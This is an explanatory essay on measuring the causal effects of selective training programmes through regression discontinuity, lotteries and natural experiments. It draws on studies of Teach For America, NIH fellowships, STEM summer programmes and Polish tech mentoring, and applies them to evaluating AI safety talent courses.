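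Admitted and rejected applicants still differ, since an admissions panel tries to pick the people who will do best. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and losers of a Russian grant competition in medicine. After the competition, the winners' publications and citations grew no faster than the losers'. Adding studies of medical grants in the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small apparent benefit. The paper attributes this benefit to young scientists who already published often and were maturing as researchers, rather than to the money. Difference-in-differences can't correct for this kind of selection if the stronger applicants are also improving faster.

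Another possible comparison group is people who won a place and turned it down. McAdam and Brandt used such a group in 2009 to study alumni of Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in poor areas of the United States. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, object that people who choose to serve differ from those who don't. For a research course, the bias could run either way, because some people might decline after losing interest in the field and others after getting a job in it.

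### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. Suppose a panel scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An applicant who scores 71 is probably very similar to one who scores 69, and a different reviewer might have reversed their scores, but only one of them gets in. If the share of applicants who would enter the field without the course rises gradually with the score, it should be almost the same at 69 and 71. A sudden jump at 70 in the share who do enter the field is then the effect of admission.

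In symbols, with S for the score and c for the cutoff:

effect at the cutoff = (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s falls towards c) − (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s rises towards c)

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff c. Unlike matching, it doesn't require the evaluator to measure prior commitment. Committed applicants can score higher, as long as their share of all applicants doesn't jump at c.

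The invented course has 60 places. Suppose 400 people apply each time, and the organisers pool ten rounds with identical results, which gives them 600 attendees and 3,400 rejected applicants. Because the cutoff may differ between rounds, they record each score as a distance from that round's cutoff. These are the applicants within 10 points of it:

| Distance from the cutoff | Applicants | In the field after three years |
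|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 points below | 210 | 42 (20%) |
| Up to 5 points below | 180 | 48 (26.7%) |
| Up to 5 points above | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| 5 to 10 points above | 150 | 85 (56.7%) |

Among all applicants, the attendees' rate of entering the field is 60 points higher than the rejected applicants'. Within 10 points of the cutoff the difference is 30 points, and within 5 points it is 23. Even that is too high, because the people just above still score about 5 points more on average than the people just below. On both sides the rate rises by 6.7 points from one band to the next, so the evaluator extends each line by half a band to reach the cutoff:

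Just above: 50% − 3.3 = 46.7%

Just below: 26.7% + 3.3 = 30%

The jump is 16.7 points. This matches the effect assumed earlier for the weaker half of the invented attendees.

The evaluator also has to choose a bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which she uses people's results, which here is 10 points. A wider bandwidth includes more people, but a straight line may no longer fit them. The stronger half of the attendees score, say, 15 points above the cutoff on average, and 97% of them enter the field. If the evaluator fitted one line to all 600 attendees, treating each as if they scored in the middle of their band, the stronger half would make the line so steep that it met the cutoff at 35% instead of 46.7%. The estimated effect would fall from 16.7 percentage points to 5.

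A narrow bandwidth leaves fewer people to compare, which makes the estimate less precise. Even with the 690 people in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 33 points. With the 69 from a single round, it would run from about −34 to 68, which is too wide to be useful. Evaluators usually report results for several bandwidths, and a large difference between those results is a reason for caution.

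The method fails if somebody can raise chosen applicants' scores to get them over the cutoff. A panel member who knows the cutoff might give an extra point to a keen applicant who scored 69. The people just above the cutoff would then include extra enthusiasts, and the jump in outcomes there would partly reflect selection. An evaluator can check for manipulation by counting applicants at each score, since it leaves too few just below the cutoff and too many just above. She can also test whether things the course could not have changed, such as earlier publications or previous applications, jump at the cutoff. The best protection is for the panel to finish scoring before it knows how many places it has.

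### Cutoffs that only change the odds

Many programmes treat the score as a guide. They take a second look at borderline applicants, admit some with lower scores, and lose others who decline their offers. The evaluator can then use a fuzzy regression discontinuity:

effect of attending = jump in the outcome / jump in attendance

Suppose 20% of applicants just below the cutoff attend the course and 80% of those just above it do. If the share who enter the field is 10 percentage points higher just above the cutoff, the estimated effect of attending is 10 / 0.6, or 16.7 points. We divide by 0.6 because the cutoff changed attendance for only 60% of the people near it, so the whole difference has to come from them. The estimate describes only those people, and it assumes that scoring above the cutoff affects a person's career only by getting her onto the course and never makes anyone less likely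 to attend.

Dobbie and Fryer used this design to study Teach For America. Its recruits, most of whom had no formal teacher training, attended a five-week summer institute and then taught for two years. In 2010 more than 46,000 people applied for just over 4,000 places. In 2007 the organisation began combining its interview marks into a single score meant to predict how well each applicant would teach. Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the 2007 applicants about a year after the recruits had finished their service.

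Teach For America had no official cutoff because it worked down its ranking until it had filled its places. The economists tried every cutoff at intervals of 0.0001 and kept the one that best separated selected applicants from rejected ones. At that score, the chance of selection jumped by about 42 percentage points and the chance of completing the two years by about 36. The jumps were well below 100 points because staff reviewed borderline applications again and about a fifth of those selected declined the offer.

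A year after it ended, service had raised people's chance of having a career in education by 43.3 percentage points and their chance of working for a school by 36.5 points. The share of applicants who completed service jumped by about 36 points at the cutoff, which implies that the share working in education jumped by roughly 16 points there (0.36 × 43.3).

The checks are mostly reassuring. Interviewers gave their marks months before anyone knew how many places there would be, and the number of applicants at each score showed no sign of manipulation. The economists compared 13 background characteristics and interview marks, and most changed smoothly at the cutoff. But people above it had lower college grades, higher marks for critical thinking and slightly lower marks for respect. You wouldn't expect that pattern if someone had been promoting the best candidates.

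The survey is a bigger worry because only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants answered it (39.8% of those who had served and 26.6% of those who had not). If serving made people 13 percentage points more likely to reply, the response rate should jump by about 5 points at the cutoff. Dobbie and Fryer found no jump, though their test could have missed one that small. *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout* avoids the problem by matching Teach For America's application records to voter files. It uses a similar design and finds that service raised turnout by 5.7 to 8.6 points. A research course could track its applicants similarly through their public profiles.

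Dobbie and Fryer also note that they can't separate the effect of the programme from that of having taught, since they believe the vast majority of applicants would not have taught without it. So the result is good evidence that an organisation can change careers by giving people a first job in a new field for two years, and much weaker evidence that five weeks of training could do so alone. Staying in the same school for a third year would also count as working in education. But they did find that recruits from 2003 to 2006 were still more likely to work in education than other applicants. The estimates for those years use a different method, because admission then depended on six combinations of minimum interview marks.

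### Fellowships for people already in research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, offers better data on research careers because it keeps records of its applicants. Reviewers score each application, and NIH funds mostly in order of score. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. They found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase on the roughly five papers a recipient would have published without it.

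Ordinary regression and regression discontinuity both gave an effect of about one paper. If admission had favoured people who were going to publish much more anyway, ordinary regression should have given the larger estimate. Selection therefore seems to have mattered less here than in LaLonde's job-training data, perhaps because all the applicants were already trained researchers. The two methods might not agree for a course whose applicants range from curious students to people who have already quit their jobs.

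In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the same economists looked at NIH's standard research grants, worth about $1.7 million each. These also led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of only 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant may find money elsewhere. In that case, the study compares an NIH grant with the next best source of funding, so the small effect doesn't show that research money is useless. Applicants who narrowly miss one fellowship may similarly join another. If the other fellowship is just as good, an evaluator will find no effect even if both fellowships cause people to change careers.

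Publications don't show whether somebody stayed in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* comes closer by using records of people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008 to track whether they later won NIH research funding. A fellowship raised the chance of winning any NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning a standard research grant, a common sign of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. These effects are useful but modest for a programme that pays people to do research full-time. They measure progress within biomedical research, so they provide little evidence about how many people a course could bring in from another field.

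### Doctors who applied to NIH during the Vietnam War

Without a usable score, an evaluator has to find the rejected applicants most similar to those admitted some other way. *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) did this for the NIH Associate Training Program, which took recent medical graduates into NIH's laboratories and research hospital for a few years. The United States was drafting doctors for the Vietnam War at the time, and service at NIH met the draft obligation.

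The draft makes this an unusually good case for studying career changes. People normally apply for research training because they want to do research, but many of these applicants also wanted to avoid the war. They probably included more people heading for ordinary medical practice than a peacetime programme would have attracted, and so more people whose careers the training could change.

The study covers 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975. Azoulay and colleagues compared physicians who attended with those who passed a first screening but were not selected. This excluded the applicants whom NIH turned down immediately, who were probably the least like the attendees. They then adjusted for differences in the two groups' recorded backgrounds. Economists call this approach selection on observables, and it needs the same unconfoundedness assumption as matching. It doesn't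 require an admission cutoff, but it also doesn't guarantee that the two groups were equally interested in research.

Attendees were twice as likely to choose a research-focused position after training. They were also considerably less likely to move into purely clinical work as their careers went on, so the difference lasted beyond the first year or two. Over their careers they published more, received more citations and won more grants. The programme also seems to have influenced what they studied, since Azoulay and colleagues found that they had acquired a distinctive style of research linking laboratory science to the treatment of patients.

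The main doubt is whether NIH picked the finalists who were keenest on research. As in the matching example, such a difference could produce the whole result. Suppose 60% of doctors with strong research ambitions and 10% of other doctors take research posts, whether or not they attend. If 80% of attendees but only 30% of rejected finalists have such ambitions, 50% of attendees and 25% of rejected finalists will enter research. But to produce a doubling by itself, a hidden characteristic must be at least twice as common among attendees as among rejected finalists. So large a gap is unlikely, because everyone had passed the same first screening and the researchers had adjusted for observed differences in background. Selection therefore probably explains part of the doubling, but not all of it.

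Some of the rejected finalists may have served in the armed forces instead, which could have interrupted a research career that was about to start. In that case the study partly compares NIH training with military service, and a peacetime programme with the same training would have a smaller effect. The associates also spent years among full-time scientists. The study is the best evidence here that research training can redirect careers, but it doesn't show that a course of five or twelve weeks would do the same.

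### The American Economic Association Summer Program

There is a similar evaluation of a much shorter programme, the summer school that the American Economic Association has run since 1974 to bring more people from underrepresented minorities into economics. About 25 students a year typically spend seven or eight weeks studying mathematics, economics and statistics and getting advice on applying for doctorates. Becker, Rouse and Chen (2014), in *Can a Summer Make a Difference?*, compared participants with people who had applied but not attended.

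A survey emailed to 1,464 people received 473 usable replies, 329 from participants and 144 from other applicants. Most of the other applicants had been unsuccessful, though some had declined a place or been unable to go. Usable records of these applicants survived only from the years when Stanford, the University of Colorado Denver and Duke hosted the programme. The most careful comparison uses people who applied to those three hosts before 2003, because they had had time to finish a doctorate. It includes at most 91 participants and 71 others.

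| Outcome | Other applicants | Estimated effect, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for an economics doctorate | 16% | 46 points |
| Started one | 11% | 45 points |
| Completed one | 9% | 26 points |
| Ever had an academic job in economics | 9% | 15 points |

These effects are very large for one summer, but they are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on completing a doctorate runs from about 6 to 46 points. The estimates changed little when the economists adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, type of college and whether a parent had a graduate degree. They find this encouraging, but they didn't adjust for grades, mathematical preparation or whether the applicant already planned to take a doctorate. Directors probably considered all of these when choosing students, so the stable estimates don't rule out a large selection effect.

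If selection explained the whole 26-point gap, 35% of participants would have completed an economics doctorate anyway, nearly four times the rate among the other applicants. That seems unlikely. Some directors looked for students who would benefit most, and all three of these hosts gave some preference to people from less elite colleges. But others, especially earlier directors, often wanted students who were ready for the top departments. Becker and colleagues fairly describe their estimates as probable upper bounds.

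Their calculation of value for money depends on the size of the effect. About 500 students attended over twenty years, at a total cost of roughly $12 million in 2013 prices. If 26% of them completed a doctorate because of the programme, it produced 130 additional doctorates at about $92,500 each. An effect of 6 percentage points would mean 30 additional doctorates at $400,000 each. The economists estimate that supporting students through a master's degree first would cost about $300,000 per doctorate, so the summer school is cheaper if its true effect is above 8 points. An evaluator can therefore seriously doubt the headline estimate and still think the programme was probably worth running.

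### When rejection changes careers

Being turned down for something they wanted can affect what applicants do next, but all these designs treat rejected applicants as if nothing had happened to them.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Applicants who scored just above the funding threshold accumulated more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no evidence that the winners did better later because of what the first grant had helped them achieve. Part of the gap arose because those who narrowly missed the grant applied less often for others.

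A comparison at the cutoff therefore measures admission against rejection. A funder who is deciding whether a course should exist needs to compare admission with a world in which there is no course and nobody gets rejected:

admission − rejection = (admission − no course) + (no course − rejection)

The last bracket is the effect of discouragement, which the invented example has so far assumed is zero. Suppose instead that rejection reduced the share of applicants just below the cutoff who entered the field from 30% to 26%. The jump would grow from 16.7 to 20.7 points, and the course would look better only because rejection had discouraged people from entering the field.

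Discouragement among rejected applicants could account for part of a recent finding about Teach For America's tutoring fellowship, Ignite. *Tutor to Teacher Pipeline Brief* (2025) compares applicants just above and just below Ignite's admission cutoff, and counts how many later applied to join Teach For America as teachers. Tutoring raised applications by 22 percentage points among men, more than double the effect among women, and by 19 points among students of colour. But the people just below the cutoff had already been rejected once by the organisation that would judge their next application. Some may have decided not to try again, or may have become teachers by another route, which a count of applications to Teach For America would miss. Discouragement could also affect the comparison for the economics summer school, since an undergraduate turned down by the profession's own association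 might well conclude that she wasn't welcome in economics.

Rejection doesn't put everybody off, as the many returning applicants to MATS show. A near-miss who spends a year improving her application may become more committed to the field, and if she gets in the following year, she has taken the course too. Both make the jump smaller. An evaluator should record whether near-misses applied again, what they applied for and whether they attended a later round. Otherwise she can't tell whether the jump overstates or understates the course's effect.

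The harm could be substantial because selective courses reject so many people. If rejection puts off five of the 340 unsuccessful applicants in one round of the invented course, fewer than 1.5% of them, that cancels out its five conversions. A study of attendees alone could not detect this harm, and a comparison with near-misses would make it look like a benefit of the course. Organisers have some control over it, since a rejection letter that says the decision was close and recommends other programmes takes little effort to write.

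### Effects away from the cutoff

Even a perfect estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. An evaluator who applied the 16.7% to all 600 attendees in the invented example would report 100 conversions when there were only 50.

The error could also go the other way. The strongest applicants to a research course often have good careers elsewhere, and the course might persuade some of them to leave careers they would otherwise have kept. Applicants near the cutoff might all want to enter the field but lack the skills to get hired, even after the course. Regression discontinuity can't show which is true, because nearly everyone with a very high score gets in, leaving no similar rejected applicants to compare them with. Teach For America selected its highest scorers with little further review, so Dobbie and Fryer's estimates can't show what service did for them.

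If the invented course grew from 60 to 90 places, its cutoff would fall. Comparing the jump in outcomes at the old and new cutoffs would then show whether the effect was larger among weaker applicants, provided that the applicants were similar in both years and the panel scored them in the same way. To use this design for alignment fellowships, evaluators would therefore need the original scores from every round, including those of rejected applicants.

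## Deciding admission by lot

When a course has more good applicants than places, its organisers can screen applications as usual, list everyone they would be happy to teach, and draw lots for the places. Everyone on the list then has the same chance of getting in, regardless of their commitment, savings, contacts or tentative job offers, and whether or not anybody recorded those things. Without the course, the winners and losers would therefore have entered the field at the same rate, apart from chance differences between the two groups. This makes the selection effect zero on average, and the confidence interval accounts for the chance differences.

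A lottery, unlike a comparison at a cutoff, gives the average effect for everyone in the draw. This estimate doesn't cover applicants whom the organisers screened out or admitted without a draw.

Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) used both random assignment and observational methods to evaluate a learning community, a programme meant to keep first-year students enrolled at a public research university. Among students who had volunteered for the experiment, neither being offered the programme nor taking part had a discernible effect. The observational methods gave large, positive and statistically significant effects. An evaluator with only the observational estimates would have recommended expanding the programme, even though it may have had no effect.

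### The offer and the course

Some winners decline their places, and a few losers get in anyway, for example by applying again the next year. Suppose 80% of winners and 5% of losers attend a course, and three years later 60% of winners and 52% of losers have switched fields. The effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who won with everyone who lost:

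effect of the offer = 60% − 52% = 8 points

Winning changed attendance for only 75% of people, the difference between 80% and 5%. As in a fuzzy regression discontinuity, dividing by that share gives the effect of attending:

effect of attending = 8 / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10.7 points

The table shows how this works for 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers, with invented switching rates that match the totals above.

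| Type of applicant | Number in each group | Winners who switch | Losers who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends only if she wins | 750 | 505 | 425 |
| Attends either way | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Never attends | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 520 |

Among the 750 people in the first row, whom economists call compliers, the course adds 80 switches, an increase of 10.7 percentage points. The evaluator can't tell which people are compliers, because a winner who attends could belong to either of the first two rows, but she can still estimate the average effect on them.

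She should follow everyone who entered the draw and do the division at the end, even though the course can't have helped the winners who never came. Those winners were mostly people with little interest in the field, and leaving them out would remove such people from the winners but not from the losers. Of the 800 winners who attended, 550 switched (69%), compared with 475 of the 950 losers who stayed away (50%). That 19-point difference is almost double the true effect.

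As with a cutoff, the division is right only if the offer itself has no effect, which isn't certain. Someone who wins a place might never attend but still mention the offer in a job application, and someone who loses the draw might give up on the field. Losing a draw should discourage people less than rejection by a panel, provided the organisers tell them it was a draw.

### Missing replies and rival courses

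A lottery makes winners and losers comparable on the day of the draw, but losers have less reason to answer a survey from the organisation that turned them away. Suppose a course has no effect, and 50 of 100 winners and 50 of 100 losers enter the field. Among the winners, 45 of the 50 in the field and 40 of the 50 outside it reply. Among the losers, 40 of the 50 in the field reply, but only 25 of the 50 outside it do. Of those who reply, 53% of winners and 62% of losers are in the field, so the course appears to keep people out. With a different pattern of replies, the same course could look effective. Records that cover both groups, such as university registers or public job profiles, largely avoid this problem.

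Losers may also take a similar course elsewhere. The lottery then compares this course with whatever the losers did instead:

measured effect = effect of this course − (share of losers who take a rival course × effect of the rival)

If two equally good courses each raise the chance of a career change by 20 percentage points, and 40% of the applicants who lose the lottery for one take the other, the measured effect is 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12 points. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to close one course, but a funder deciding whether such courses should exist at all needs a figure nearer 20.

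The evaluator can't recover the 20 by dropping applicants who lost the lottery and went elsewhere. They were probably the keenest, so removing them would bring back the selection effect. She should find out what everyone who lost the lottery did and report it alongside the result.

### Summer programmes for high-school students

In *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (2022), Cohodes, Ho and Robles studied three free programmes in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) at an elite American technical university. The programmes mainly served high-school students from groups underrepresented in those subjects. Two were held on campus, one for six weeks and the other for one week. The third ran online for six months, with a five-day visit. The figures below come from a 2024 revision of the study, which the Journal of Human Resources published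 in 2026 as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*.

The trial covered 2,084 applicants from 2014 to 2016, including 1,073 in the control group. In the control group, 52% earned a STEM degree within six years of leaving high school.

| Programme | Students offered a place | Share who accepted | Effect of the offer on STEM degrees (95% interval) | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 231 | 87% | 11.5 points (−1 to 24) | 13.2 points |
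| One week | 308 | 85% | 11.5 points (1 to 22) | 13.5 points |
| Online | 472 | 77% | 2.8 points (−2 to 7) | 3.6 points |

The last column divides each effect by the share who accepted, because the university offered no places to the control group.

About 64% of the students offered a place on either campus programme earned a STEM degree. An organiser who credited the programme with that whole figure would overstate the effect of the offer more than fivefold.

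The draw was more complicated than a simple lottery. The university wanted its highest-ranked applicants to get something, so in 2015 and 2016 it drew lots among them for the three programmes, and only lower-ranked applicants could end up with nothing. (The 2014 rules were slightly different.) The online programme is therefore the only one that the researchers could compare directly with the control group. For the six-week programme, they had to add two comparisons:

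(six weeks − online) + (online − control) = 8.8 + 3.0 = 11.8 points

The first comparison uses stronger applicants than the second, so the sum is right only if the online programme helps both groups equally. The 11.5 in the table comes from a joint analysis with a similar assumption. Cohodes and colleagues found only limited evidence that effects varied with applicants' ratings, but the campus results still depend partly on a statistical model.

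The odds of winning also differed by sex. The university wanted equal numbers of young women and men, but fewer young women applied. Women made up half of those offered places but only 31% of the control group. The researchers therefore compared applicants of the same sex, year, regional priority and ranking group. They also left out a few applicants to whom the university had guaranteed places.

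Among students offered places, 85–90% answered the first long survey, compared with 65% of the control group. The degree results come from university and national enrolment records rather than the survey. Many control students attended other summer programmes, so the trial measured what the programmes being studied added to the alternatives.

Cohodes and colleagues conclude that changes in where students applied and enrolled probably explain most of the rise in graduation. Students offered places applied to more selective universities, and 78% of those offered the six-week programme applied to the host university, compared with 32% of the control group. The programmes did not work by making students more interested in science, since 93% of survey respondents in both groups planned to major in a STEM subject after the summer. Students offered places did slightly better on a calculus question,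 but the difference was not statistically significant. The programmes caused the rise in graduation, but only a small part of it looks like a result of training.

The extra five weeks on campus produced no visible gain in STEM degrees. The longer programme cost about $15,000 per student and the shorter one about $2,000. Based on the estimated effects of attending, each additional STEM degree cost roughly $114,000 in the longer programme and $15,000 in the shorter one. The effects are too uncertain to take that ratio literally, but the longer programme would have to be several times as effective as the shorter one to match its cost per additional degree.

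A companion paper, *Residential versus Online?* (2024), concludes that only the in-person programmes increased STEM degrees. However, in the main study's direct comparisons, neither campus programme's lead of about 9 points over the online programme was statistically significant.

### Women moving into technology jobs

The closest evidence on adult career changers comes from Poland. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) evaluated two programmes run by Dare IT, an organisation that helps women enter the technology sector. Participants already had some technical skills but no technology job. They averaged about seven years of work experience, and nearly half were over 30.

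In the first programme, Mentoring, each participant met a senior woman from the industry once a week for four months. Mentors normally chose their own mentees. For the trial, Athey and Palikot asked each mentor to name two applicants she would be happy to take, then chose one of the two by lot. Of 160 mentors, 151 agreed. The other nine did not want to spend time choosing someone they might not get to mentor. Research fellowships in which mentors choose their own scholars could use the same design.

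At twelve months, 61% of the 151 mentees had a technology job, compared with 46% of the 147 women in the control group. The difference was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26.

Athey and Palikot also followed 628 women who had applied but were outside the trial, most of whom had not been chosen by a mentor. About a quarter of them were late applicants to Dare IT's other programme. At twelve months, 28% of the 628 had a technology job, 33 points below the figure for mentees. Based on the lottery, the course accounts for 15 of those points and selection for 18, so more than half of the apparent benefit of mentoring came from the mentors' choice of mentees. A plot in the study shows a selection gap of 24 points and a course effect of 9, but it leaves out people who listed only the year they started their job.

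Some mentors seem to have been much better than others at choosing people they could help. Among applicants chosen by mentors with management experience, 38% of the control group found technology jobs, and mentoring raised that share by 26 percentage points. Among those chosen by other mentors, 55% of the control group found such jobs, and mentoring added nothing. About 55% of the people these other mentors worked with also found technology jobs, and someone reading a report on alumni would have given the mentors full credit. Managers may also have been more useful mentors, with better contacts, so the result doesn't prove that they chose better. But it shows that ranking mentors by where their mentees end up can be very misleading.

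The second programme, Challenges, cost about $15 per person and ran online. Participants completed six assignments, one every two weeks, to build a portfolio they could show employers. Dare IT had promised places to the first 100 applicants, so Athey and Palikot excluded those women and drew lots among the other 425. At twelve months, 38% of winners and 27% of losers had a technology job, a difference of 11 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 21).

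Of the 183 winners in the analysis, 41 submitted no assignments. If the programme had no effect on them, its effect on the rest was 11.3 / 0.776, or 14.6 points. This estimate is probably a little high, because the 41 could still attend webinars and join the programme's online community.

The Challenges result is less certain than the interval suggests. Seventeen winners found technology jobs before the programme began and dropped out. Athey and Palikot excluded them but could not exclude the losers who would have dropped out for the same reason. The researchers report that counting the 17 as successes does not change their conclusions.

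They also lacked usable LinkedIn data for 17 of the remaining winners and 7 of the losers. They report that the result stays significant under extreme assumptions about missing people. But in the very unlikely case that none of those winners and all of those losers had found technology jobs, the difference would shrink to between 5 and 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

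The two programmes seem to have worked in different ways. Mentoring added about 53 LinkedIn connections to an average of 225, while Challenges had no detectable effect on connections. Mentoring also reduced the share of women who took new jobs outside technology by about 8 points. Roughly half of its effect therefore came from women who would otherwise have found a different kind of job. These women count fully as field switchers, although measuring only employment would have missed them.

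Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, ran a similar trial in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. They offered places on an intensive, part-time coding course to a random subset of the women who applied, and reported gains among participants soon after it ended. The winners also received scholarships covering most of the tuition, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the teaching and the money. Aramburu (2022), in the trial's registration, describes a second draw to select women who would be encouraged to form a team with another woman in the class. Using separate draws for different parts of a programme can show which parts matter.

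A follow-up so soon after a course can't show whether the course caused people to change careers or only sped up changes they would have made anyway. The Polish trial's twelve-month follow-up has the same limitation to a lesser degree.

### Economists who already had research jobs

The American Economic Association's CeMENT workshop mentors women who are assistant professors of economics at institutions where promotion depends heavily on research. The organisers designed it as a randomised trial. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) reports that women in the treatment group were more likely than those in the control group to stay in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics.

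*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), an interim evaluation by Blau, Currie and colleagues, found that after five years, the women treated in 2004 had on average 0.4 more federal research grants and three more publications than the control group. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top-tier outlet. Effects at three years, for the 2004 and 2006 cohorts together, were smaller but significant.

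Each cohort had only 30 to 40 participants, according to Athey and Palikot. With 35 women in each group, an estimated effect of 25 percentage points would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 48. The interim results are therefore good evidence that mentoring helped, but they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

CeMENT is the only one of these trials to follow people with established research careers. Every participant already worked in economics, so the workshop could only help her stay and advance in the field, not enter it. The share of alumni still in academia would start at 100% and fall, and nobody could tell from that share alone whether the workshop had slowed the decline.

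### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

Sometimes an accident prevents an event that people had already decided to attend. In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac's approach forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at less than 48 hours' notice. Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the cancellation to study how conferences affect academic collaboration. The political scientists had shown their interest by planning to go, and they didn't meet only because of the weather.

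The economists examined the publications and working papers of 17,468 academics, according to a summary in The Iceberg. They calculated that the people due to attend should have produced 624 joint papers, but they produced only 548, Times Higher Education reported. That is a shortfall of about 12%. Academics from distant institutions who worked on closely related subjects lost the most, which makes sense if the meeting would have been their best chance to talk.

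If the conference had gone ahead, its organisers could have pointed to 624 joint papers by attendees. On these estimates, 548 of them (88%) would have appeared anyway.

An accidental cancellation is not quite as good as a lottery. The hurricane cancelled the meeting for everyone, so no randomly chosen group attended the same conference that year. The 624 is an estimate of what would have happened, and it could be wrong if collaboration in political science was changing for other reasons. An evaluator would face the same difficulty if illness or a visa problem cancelled a course at the last minute. She could compare the admitted applicants with those from other years, but job prospects might have changed, and many of the applicants whose course was cancelled would probably attend the next round.

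### What applies to researchers changing fields

The lottery losers' results are probably more useful to an evaluator of research courses than the exact effects. The table compares the shares of winners and losers who earned a STEM degree or got a technology job.

| Programme | Winners | Losers | Losers' rate as a share of winners' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week or one-week summer programme | 64% | 52% | 82% |
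| Online summer programme | 55% | 52% | 95% |
| Mentoring | 61% | 46% | 75% |
| Challenges | 38% | 27% | 70% |

If the programmes put nobody off, between 70% and 95% of the winners' successes would have happened without an offer. In the invented cohort of sixty, 40 of the 45 people who entered the field (89%) would have done so anyway, so that example was not too pessimistic. The losers had passed the same screening or wanted the same thing enough to apply, and many succeeded by another route. Alumni of selective research courses also applied and passed a screening, so there is good reason to expect a high counterfactual rate for them too, though the exact rate could be quite different.

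The size of the effect in the high-school trial should not carry over to a thirty-year-old physicist. Those students were about to choose a university, and advice at that moment could alter their next four years, but she has no equivalent choice to make. The programmes helped students act on an existing wish to study science, and that is more likely to apply to her. The same may be true of ARENA's participants, who arrived already confident about the field.

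The Polish women were closer in age and situation to people who take research courses, and the outcome measured was a change of field. Like many would-be researchers, they needed contacts and proof of their skills. But most research posts require more specialised knowledge than a junior technology job, and four months of weekly meetings differs greatly from five weeks of full-time study. The effects also varied with experience. Challenges added 28 points for women with less than five years of work experience and nothing for the others, while Mentoring helped only the more experienced women. These groups are small, but the differences between them are a reason not to apply one average to a cohort that mixes recent graduates with senior engineers.

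None of these trials gave adults several weeks of full-time research training and then checked whether they had moved into a new research field. Thomas-Walters found no published randomised comparison among the 17 AI safety programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* The *2015 Longitudinal Study* by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which followed participants in its reasoning workshops, had no control group either. Organisers have practical and ethical objections to giving out places by lot, but without a trial they have to rely on estimates from programmes unlike their own.

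The size of the job market is another important difference. Poland's technology sector employed about 250,000 people in 2021, so a winner who found a job there hardly affected the losers' chances. In a research field with a few hundred posts, a winner might get a job that a loser would otherwise have had. That one job would raise the winners' rate and lower the losers' rate, so it would be counted twice in the difference between them.

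## From one person's career to growth of the field

If a field has a hundred posts and all of them are filled, it has a hundred researchers, whoever they are. A course can completely change a participant's career by helping her win one of those posts, but the field gains only if she does the job better than the person who would otherwise have had it.

Thomas-Walters, who audited the 17 AI safety programmes, counts a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have entered the field and the post would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Evaluators can investigate the first condition with surveys, matching, cutoffs and lotteries, but they have to ask employers about the second. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition. The nearest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice charity, which reported 15 headhunting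 placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Those organisations might still have found someone just as good.

The condition about the post is a matter of degree. If the runner-up would have done 80% as much useful work, the placement adds the other 20%. The effect also depends on what the runner-up does next. If she takes a job elsewhere in the field that would have stayed empty, the field has grown by one person. If she instead takes a job that a third candidate would have filled, and that candidate goes back to writing software, the field hasn't grown.

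### Job counselling in 235 French labour markets

An ordinary randomised trial counts a job twice if a beneficiary takes it from someone in the control group. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013) describes a trial designed to measure this displacement. The programme offered job counselling to French people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had spent at least six months unemployed or underemployed. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies.

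The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then chose at random which job seekers in each market would get the offers. This let them use the markets with no counselling to measure what happens without the programme, and the people who missed out in the other markets to measure what happens to job seekers who have to compete with its beneficiaries.

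Eight months later, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same markets who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in markets with no counselling. People offered counselling were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than people in markets without it.

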